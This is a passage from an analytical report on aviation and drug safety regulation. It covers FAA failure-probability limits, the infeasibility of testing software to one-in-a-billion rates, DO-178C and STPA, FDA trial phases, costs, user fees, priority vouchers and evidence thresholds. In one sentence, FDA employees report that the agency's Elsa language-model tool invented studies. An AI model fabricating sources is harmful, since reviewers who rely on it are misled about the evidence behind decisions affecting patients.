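This combination is within the catastrophic limit, but the design still does not comply. The latent failure has a 1 in 250 chance of being present by the end of the 1,000 hours, and the FAA allows no more than 1 in 1,000. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would bring the chance within that limit. The probabilities of the example's seven failure combinations add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, so the system as a whole also meets the one-in-a-billion limit, although three of the combinations break the rules on latent failures.

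The other two break a second rule, which assumes that the latent failure has already happened and requires that the active failures that could then cause a catastrophe together occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Without these rules, some aircraft could fly for long periods with only one weak safeguard left while the fleet's average risk still looked acceptable.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which introduced both limits, acknowledged that the agency's earlier rules did not stop it from certifying such designs. The limits cover catastrophes that just two failures can cause, and a company must first show that it cannot practically eliminate the problem through design. They took effect in September 2024, more than four years after EASA added similar ones.

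### Why testing cannot show such low rates

A manufacturer cannot simply fly an aircraft until it has shown that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

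T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without that failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours. A manufacturer that flew 2,000 hours of tests without a particular failure could be 95% confident only that the failure occurs less than about once in 700 hours.

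*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot practically show that the software controlling aircraft and other dangerous machines meets such a low failure limit. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

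For hardware, engineers can get around the problem by calculating a system's failure rate from the rates of its parts. A manufacturer can support a claim that a part fails once in 100,000 hours with about 300,000 hours of failure-free operation, which is feasible for a part already in wide use. Combining two or three such parts in a fault tree then gives a much lower rate for the system. This works only if the parts fail independently, which is often a reasonable assumption when they have separate power supplies and good shielding.

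Assuming that failures are independent works poorly for software. Programs do not wear out, and any mistake is in every copy from the first day. Two computers running the same program will make the same error on the same input. Separate teams can write different versions, but people tend to make mistakes in similar places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

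Testers also cannot safely extrapolate from a shorter trial. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true figure might be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

Another idea is to track how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a real program, which failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a flight-control system. Finding the last of those bugs would take an expected 340,000 years of testing.

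### Development assurance

The FAA uses development assurance in place of a measured failure rate. Development assurance is a planned series of checks meant to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The checks get stricter as the possible effect of a mistake gets worse. For software, the FAA accepts the industry guidelines DO-178C, published in 2012. They have five levels, from Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, to Level E, for software with no effect on safety.

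Rushby counts 66 objectives for Level A software in the previous edition, DO-178B, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The objectives include reviewing the requirements, tracing each one to the code that implements it, and strictly controlling changes. People outside the development team must do some of this work.

Under one Level A objective, testers must write their tests from the requirements, and those tests must thoroughly exercise the branches in the code. The tests can do this only if the requirements are very detailed. Testing this way also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

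These checks cover how a company wrote its software, but the safety limits concern how often the aircraft fails. Level A had only one more objective than Level B, yet its software is meant for functions that must fail a hundred times less often. Level A also requires more independent checking, but nobody has shown that the extra work makes failures a hundred times less likely, and by Butler and Finelli's argument no experiment could show this.

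Rushby offers a partial answer, drawing on earlier work by other researchers. Assessors cannot measure a failure rate of one in a billion, but they can judge how likely a program is to be free of dangerous faults. If they are right to put that probability at 99%, the program has at most a 1% chance of ever causing a safety failure, however many hours it flies. More checking can reasonably raise their confidence, so the levels make some sense. But the 99% is still a judgement based on checks of the process, not a measurement of how the program behaves.

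The safety record is stronger evidence. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in airline passenger service to a software error. He partly credited factors outside the guidelines, such as thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and slow changes in design. An industry with newer companies and faster design changes might follow the same guidelines and have a worse safety record.

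### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and Thomas argue in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) that the method has a deeper problem because it dates from a time when accidents usually started with a broken part. In most software-related accidents, they say, the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, so checking the code more carefully against them would not have helped. They add that software links parts of an aircraft that engineers treat as independent, and that nobody can put a meaningful probability on unsafe behaviour by software or by the people supervising it.

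*The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* points out that the MCAS software, for example, correctly carried out requirements to push the nose down after a sensor failed. The article accepts Leveson's point about flawed requirements but argues that formal methods can help. These methods express requirements in precise mathematical language, so software tools can check that they are complete and consistent.

Leveson and Thomas reply that such languages can make requirements harder to read for specialists in other fields, who may be the ones who would notice the danger. They are probably right about MCAS. An instruction to act on one sensor can be clear and consistent, but seeing what is wrong with it requires knowing how sensors fail and how pilots react.

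Defenders of the existing method can point out that its single-failure rule would have caught the problem with MCAS if Boeing had graded the failure correctly. But the grade depended on an assumption about pilots, and Leveson and Thomas say the method is weak at handling such assumptions.

Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers using it study how people and software control the aircraft, and look for situations where a control action would be dangerous even though nothing has failed. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial that the FAA sponsored. About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization, applied STPA to real systems. They found flaws that separate teams using standard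 methods had missed. Most participants believed STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

The trial is encouraging, but it was not neutral. Thomas helped develop STPA, Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA, and many of the findings came from surveys of the participants. Nobody used the method on a full certification project, and it needs an experienced leader to work well. The participants also noticed that a company that finds new dangers with a better method has little reason to tell the regulator, because doing so could delay its certificate.

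Another remedy would be to keep checking a safety assessment after the aircraft enters service. Vincent wrote in 2021 that the industry had no systematic process for confirming that an assessment's assumptions remained valid throughout an aircraft's life. Authorities might review them after an accident or incident, but modern aircraft record enough data to test many of them continuously.

### Machine learning in aircraft

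Machine learning makes the problem with requirements worse. Development assurance depends on tracing each written requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network that recognises a runway in a camera image learns from examples, without anyone writing a rule for each thing it does. Engineers can review its training data and test it on new images, but they cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of the network. Testing the network enough to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours is as impractical as it is for ordinary software.

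The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building experience. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. The first kind fits existing certification better because the regulator examines the same system that flies, while a system that keeps learning could behave differently after approval.

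In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It extends development assurance to the data and the training process, so it also faces the old objection that this certifies a process instead of behaviour.

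## How a drug is tested and approved

Drug regulators rely more on experiments than aviation authorities do, because nobody can calculate from a molecule's structure whether it will help a patient. The experiments end with trials in hundreds or thousands of people, which is usually enough to measure a drug's main benefits and risks.

### From the laboratory to the first human dose

A company first tests a potential drug on cells and animals to learn how the body absorbs it, which organs it damages and what dose is poisonous. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this stage lasts 31 months on average and that 68% of compounds go on to human trials.

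Animal studies are poor predictors of whether a treatment will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, found that 20% led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of 83 drugs with enough human results to classify, three had won approval as new drugs for the condition tested, and four more had done so with some qualification.

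Before giving the compound to people, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and the plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to review it and can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators and misleading material for volunteers. Holds are rare, and the agency more often suggests improvements.

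A drug's first human trial can go ahead if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Congress ended a similar rule for the sale of new drugs in 1962, but the rule makes more sense for a trial that exposes a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also approve the trial. Its members include scientists and at least one non-scientist. They check that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. Many boards belong to the hospital or university where the trial takes place, and others are businesses that charge for their reviews, so they are not always fully independent.

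### The three phases

The table combines the FDA's typical trial sizes with average durations from Sertkaya and colleagues. The pass rates for 2014 to 2023 come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a paper from the data company Citeline.

| Stage | Main question | People in a typical trial | Average length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | How much can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | 28 months | 47.3% |
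| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | 34 months | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work, and what harm does it do? | 300 to 3,000 | 38 months | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 16 months | 91.8% |

A phase usually includes two or three trials, and the phases often overlap. Of 1,000 drug candidates that enter Phase 1, about 473 reach Phase 2, 132 reach Phase 3, 73 are submitted to the FDA for marketing approval, and 67 are approved.

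In Phase 1, researchers give the heart drug mostly to healthy volunteers, although they test cancer drugs in people with cancer. They base the first doses on the animal data, then adjust them while watching for side effects. Chancellor found that the Phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Companies now often include patients in these trials and look for early signs that a drug works, so they can drop a weak one before paying for larger trials. A drug that fails Phase 1 is therefore not necessarily unsafe.

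Phase 2 is the first serious test in people with the disease, and most of the remaining candidates fail at this stage. The trials are too small to prove that the drug helps, but they give the company a better idea of the right dose and what to measure next.

Phase 3 normally includes the pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence for approval. In a typical pivotal trial, a computer randomly assigns some patients to the heart drug and others to a placebo or an existing treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what. The company then compares deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, but it can easily miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases.

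Chancellor puts the overall success rate at 6.7%, down from 10.4% in a 2014 analysis. It varies from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. The figures count a drug tested for two diseases as two candidates, so the share of drugs that win approval for at least one use is probably higher. Chancellor suggests that the rate fell because companies have already found the easier drugs and existing treatments make it harder for a new one to stand out. Stricter regulators are an unlikely explanation, since the pass rate at the review stage has stayed around 90%.

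### Control over a trial in progress

The company must write down in advance which outcome will decide whether a pivotal trial has succeeded and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever happened to look best.

The FDA gives companies wide latitude in designing trials and does not require them to take its advice. But an average Phase 3 programme costs $89 million, and the FDA will later judge the results, so a company has good reason to meet the agency's staff after Phase 2 and settle any objections. It can also ask the agency to agree in writing to the design of a pivotal trial.

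When patients and researchers don't know who is taking the drug, it is harder for them to notice that it is killing people. Large trials that measure serious outcomes therefore usually have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, if its benefit is already clear, or if it has no realistic chance of succeeding.

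### What development costs

Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that a company spends an average of $173 million directly on each approved drug, in 2018 dollars. Successful drugs also have to pay for the failures. The researchers accounted for this by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it would eventually win approval. In their data, Phase 1 cost $7.1 million per drug, and one in eight drugs that entered it won approval:

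$7.1 million ÷ 0.125 ≈ $57 million per approved drug

Including failures at every stage raises the total to $516 million. The result depends heavily on the success rate. At Chancellor's rate of 6.7%, the Phase 1 figure would be $106 million instead of $57 million.

The money is also tied up for years. The researchers assumed that investors could earn 11% a year above inflation elsewhere, so $1 million spent ten years before approval counts as about $3 million. This adjustment brings the average to $879 million. Laboratory and animal work makes up 7% of direct spending but 40% of the adjusted figure, because it comes first and most compounds fail later.

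Other estimates are much higher. *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation*, by the consultancy Deloitte, puts the average cost at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. It covers 20 of the largest companies, while Sertkaya and colleagues used prices in trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. Development may also be getting slower. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by the research firm IQVIA, gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that gaps between trials grew by three months.

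### The FDA's review

If the heart drug succeeds in Phase 3, the company submits a marketing application with its study results, manufacturing details and a proposed label. Doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists at the FDA review the application.

The FDA receives data on individual patients as well as the company's summaries. Its statisticians can rerun the main analyses and check, for example, whether the result depends on how the company counted patients who dropped out. The AI Now Institute notes that the agency's analysis sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. Unlike the FAA, the FDA does not delegate such findings to the company's staff, although the company designs and pays for the trials.

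FDA inspectors visit a selection of trial sites and compare the submitted data with the original medical records, because reanalyzing the data will not expose a patient whom a dishonest doctor invented. They also inspect factories.

For difficult decisions, the agency can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, but it does not have to follow the vote. BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026) reports that the FDA went against its committees in three of seven cases in 2025, a much higher rate than in 2020–2024, though seven cases are too few to establish a trend. Committee meetings have resumed since Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner in May 2026, according to BioSpace's *White House yanks Overton nomination hours before committee vote*.

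Approval covers only the use stated on the label. If the trials enrolled adults with severe heart failure, the label will normally say so, and the company may not advertise the drug for children or for mild cases. The company needs new evidence and a further approval to add a use. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, so the FDA has tighter control over a company's claims than over how people use the drug.

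When the FDA rejects an application, it tells the company what is wrong, and the company can resubmit it. This helps explain the high pass rate at this stage. Companies have also abandoned most of the weak drugs by then, so the rate is not good evidence that reviewers are lenient.

### User fees and deadlines

Taxpayers paid for drug reviews until 1992, when companies were complaining about long delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the FDA charge companies, and in return the agency committed to review deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. For most new drugs, the FDA first has 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to approve or reject it within ten months for a standard review or six for a priority review.

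AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) acknowledges that the fees give the FDA enough money to do its reviews. But the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay, which the institute believes significantly weakens the agency's power. Congress also has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry beforehand.

A company pays the fee whether or not its drug is approved, so the FDA earns nothing extra by approving an application. The negotiations between the agency and the industry are more worrying, because they give companies regular influence over what the FDA promises, and speed is easier to measure than careful judgement. If the FDA relied entirely on Congress for funding, however, a budget cut could leave it without enough reviewers.

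### How Europe differs

In the European Union, national authorities and ethics committees decide whether a trial may start. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is involved mainly when a company applies to sell the drug. Its committee on human medicines has members from every EU country and appoints two of its members to lead separate assessments. The committee has up to 210 days to give an opinion, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then makes the legal decision. The EMA also gets most of its income from fees.

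The EMA has traditionally relied on the company's analyses and asked for more when it had doubts, whereas the FDA routinely works from the patient data. The EMA has been testing the FDA's approach in a pilot project.

Companies often apply in the United States first. According to the *Regulatory approval indicator* (2026) from EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, Europe had approved 77% of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2021, but only 38% of those it approved in 2025. The count dates from April 2026, so Europe had had five years to approve the 2021 drugs and only months to approve some of the 2025 ones. That alone could account for much of the difference.

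### Staff losses and review speed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). It later sought to hire about 2,200 people across the agency, but still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its leadership has also changed repeatedly. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him in November. On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner.

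Reviews have not slowed much so far. Median review times in 2025 matched the user-fee goals (Silverman, *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year*, 2026). The FDA approved 56 novel therapies that year, down from 59 in 2024. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, while novel approvals rose from 19 to 26. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that approvals reflect how well the agency was working months before. The counts also don't measure whether the remaining reviewers checked each application as thoroughly as before.

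The agency adopted AI for its own work during the same period. In June 2025 it gave employees Elsa, a language-model tool for reading, writing and summarising documents. Agency leaders said it would save reviewers time, but some employees told reporters that it had invented studies. An invented study could mislead a reviewer who did not check the source, and a reviewer who checks everything saves less time. By July 2026, turnover at the top had made the future of the agency's AI strategy uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

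### The priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher that would cut a drug's review from 10–12 months to one or two. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for giving one, including addressing a public health crisis, meeting a large unmet medical need, lowering prices and moving production to the United States. The last two have no bearing on whether a drug works. The agency says the legal standards for approval remain the same, and that its review teams make their own recommendations before a council of senior staff discusses them. The FDA centre responsible for the product makes the final decision.

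BioCentury's *Makary’s priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* reports that industry executives welcomed the plan. Supporters can point to a Johnson & Johnson drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which reduced deaths by 54% in a Phase 3 trial. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the FDA approved the combination within the promised two months. A review that is eight months shorter can matter a great deal to patients with a fatal disease.

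Critics doubt that the FDA can do the same work in that time. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said such short reviews had no scientific precedent and that the agency lacked the resources for them. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* also reported that officials had told staff reviewing an obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps. A health department spokesman replied that the programme prioritised "gold standard scientific review".

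The other objection is political. The White House repeatedly announced vouchers alongside price cuts by the companies receiving them. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said the barrier between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*).

The FDA rejected one drug that had a voucher and delayed two others, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. Twelve of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, which cites Reuters. The agency had issued no new vouchers since Makary left, and the council had stopped working, but the FDA said that work under the pilot was continuing. These drugs are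 too new for anyone to know whether the short reviews missed more dangers than ordinary reviews do.

### Knowledge that companies would not otherwise produce

A company that can sell a drug without testing it has little reason to find out whether it works. A good trial is expensive and may show that the drug doesn't work, and even a favourable result can help competitors with similar drugs. Requiring approval before sale gives the company a reason to run the trial.

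The AI Now Institute, crediting the law professor Amy Kapczynski, says that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies study them. The FDA also publishes much of what it learns, so doctors, insurers and other researchers can use it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, argues that its power over the market also shaped medical research methods, including the division of trials into phases.

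In 1962, Congress required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. By 1984, the agency had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, even though companies had been selling them and doctors had been prescribing them for years.

Companies still mostly study the questions that approval depends on. The FDA does not generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones, so doctors often must choose between approved drugs that no company has tested against each other.

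## How much proof a drug regulator demands, and what delay costs

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or does more harm than good, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. Statisticians call approving a useless drug a Type I error and rejecting a useful one a Type II error. For a trial of a given size, demanding stronger proof makes Type I errors rarer and Type II errors more common. A larger trial makes both rarer, but it takes longer, and patients outside the trial have to wait for the result.

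### The legal standard and the 2.5% threshold

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, on which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label says. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that the controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation.

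The law sets no numerical threshold. By convention, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as good at most 2.5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. The table assumes that 1,000 drugs reach pivotal trials and that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

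| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | About 22 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | About 12 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 | 0.1% |

When few of the drugs work, the second trial stops about 22 ineffective drugs but also stops nine effective ones. When half of them work, it stops about 12 ineffective drugs and 45 effective ones.

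These odds hold only if the regulator sees every trial. If a company could run five trials and submit only the best two, it would get a useless drug approved about 0.6% of the time, almost ten times as often. The FDA therefore considers all relevant trials, and a sound trial that finds no effect can undermine a favourable one.

The odds also account only for chance, and a badly run trial can mislead in other ways. If a drug has an obvious side effect, patients may guess that they are taking it and try harder on a walking test. Two identical trials can share such a flaw, so the FDA finds two trials with different designs more persuasive. It also requires the benefit to be large enough to matter to patients, because a very large trial can detect a trivial benefit.

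### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA generally read the law as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress said that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could be enough, and the exception has since become common. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

In February 2026 FDA Commissioner Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for drug approvals. They argued that a poor comparison group or a badly chosen outcome can produce a wrong answer "even with two, three, or four studies", according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.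 They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and expected cheaper development to produce more drugs. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, objected that Makary and Prasad cited no evidence for this predicted "surge".

Makary and Prasad were right that a second bad trial adds little, but even a good trial can succeed by luck. A company could get the same protection against luck from one trial as from two by using a significance threshold of 0.0625%. That trial would need almost twice as many patients as an ordinary one to keep a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. Most of the saving from dropping the second trial therefore comes from accepting weaker trial evidence and relying on other information to compensate.

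The FDA's draft guide of June 2026 describes two ways to combine a single pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence. One pairs an ordinary pivotal trial with strong evidence from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar approved drugs. The other allows weaker supporting evidence, mostly from early trials, if the pivotal trial is "highly persuasive". Such a trial would typically measure something like survival, enrol a broad range of patients, lose track of few of them, and find consistent benefits across important groups. The FDA also removed an earlier statement that one large trial could be equivalent to two, so a company with a single trial must always supply confirmatory evidence.

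Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) calls a single trial the new default and suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* notes that the draft does not explicitly adopt that default, and that both officials who announced the default have left the agency. The second reading is closer to the text, which still lets reviewers recommend another trial. The draft is not binding, and the FDA invited comments until September 22, 2026.

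### Bayesian methods

The June draft also treats the 2.5% threshold as adjustable. If scientists understand a disease poorly and have little reason to expect the drug to work, one trial at 2.5% may let through too many useless drugs, as in the first row of the table. For a rare or fatal disease with no good treatment, the FDA may accept a looser threshold.

Bayesian statistics lets researchers formally use what they knew before a trial. They begin with a prior, a set of probabilities for how well the drug works, and update it with the trial's results. This gives them a direct probability that the drug helps, such as 98%. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, covers trials that use these methods for their main conclusion. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be most useful for rare diseases and for children,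 where a company may not find enough patients for a conventional trial.

A company could choose an optimistic prior to make its drug look better. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that companies must justify their priors, define success explicitly, and work out the design's error rates in advance, often by simulation. Some statisticians wanted the FDA to go further. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticises the FDA's draft guidance because the first approach it presents is to calibrate the trial to the usual Type I error rate. A design that must still fail a useless drug 97.5% of the time benefits little from favourable prior evidence.

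### Matching the threshold to the disease

A 2.5% threshold treats approving a useless drug as equally serious whether the disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which threshold would do the least total harm for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

Their model assumes a 50% chance that a new drug works. If it doesn't, it has side effects, which harm the patients who take it in the trial and, if the regulator approves it, everyone with the disease. If it works, patients suffer when the regulator rejects it and while they wait for the trial to finish. The expected harm is:

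½ × c₁ × (αN + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + 0.00004n)

Here N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. A useless drug passes with probability α, the threshold, and a working drug fails with probability β. The harm per person is c₁ for side effects and c₂ for going without a working drug. The researchers took c₁ as 0.07 for every disease, based on the national burden of harm from medical treatment. They estimated c₂ from each disease's deaths and disability, on a scale where 1 is death. They then found the trial size and threshold that minimized the total harm.

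| Disease | People with it | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Coronary heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, going without a working drug is about ten times as bad as suffering the side effects of a useless one, so the model's threshold lets through many more useless drugs. Prostate cancer appears mild because most patients live with it for years and have treatments. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

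The number of patients mainly affects the size of the trial, which is larger for common diseases because a mistake about them harms more people. Above about 200,000 patients, the number has almost no effect on the threshold. For rarer diseases, the model's optimal trials are smaller, and its thresholds are looser to avoid missing good drugs. The threshold is 4.5% for a form of viral pneumonia with 15,000 patients and 1.5% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is about as severe but affects 32 million people.

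The direction of these results is convincing, but the exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Increasing the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises its best threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also assumes that the drug has only a small effect, yet counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a working drug, as if the drug were a cure. If the drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas would give a threshold of roughly 4%.

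The model also leaves out how companies would respond. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have reason to test weaker candidates, and the chance that a new drug works would fall below 50%. The model omits what patients and insurers would pay for useless drugs, and the possibility that regulators would later discover a mistake and withdraw the drug.

### The drug-lag dispute

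Critics have argued since the 1970s that the FDA's demands do more harm than good. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness. He used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the actual number of about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs would have been mostly bad, and estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on medicines.

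At about the same time, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients had received many useful drugs years earlier. He called the difference a "drug lag".

Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that a simple count gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. New drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries but further in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused part of the decline there. Peltzman also judged the value of drugs largely by what doctors prescribed. The FDA later found many older drugs ineffective, which considerably weakens that part of his argument.

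Better evidence on delay came after companies began paying user fees in 1992 and reviews became faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even under extreme assumptions, about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. This is a strong argument for giving the agency enough reviewers, but it doesn't show that requiring less proof would help, because the fees shortened reviews without changing the legal standard of proof.

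People harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than people harmed by delay. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and arrives two years late, 10,000 people who might have lived die, but their families don't know that the drug could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay by the economist Alex Tabarrok, places these victims in an "invisible graveyard". Newspapers report on the victims of an approved drug and blame the FDA, so officials have a personal reason to be too cautious.

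That is probably true, but the victims of delay are sometimes visible. AIDS patients who wanted faster access to experimental drugs protested outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and the agency issued rules that year to treat drugs for life-threatening diseases more flexibly. Patient groups and companies with drugs under review also press for approval. And useless drugs have invisible victims, because a patient who dies after taking one appears to have died of the disease.

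### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

It can take years to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The law still requires substantial evidence, but it can be evidence of the drug's effect on the surrogate. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If research has already established that the surrogate predicts benefit, the surrogate can support ordinary approval.

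A drug can improve a plausible surrogate and still increase deaths. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a trial in which 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

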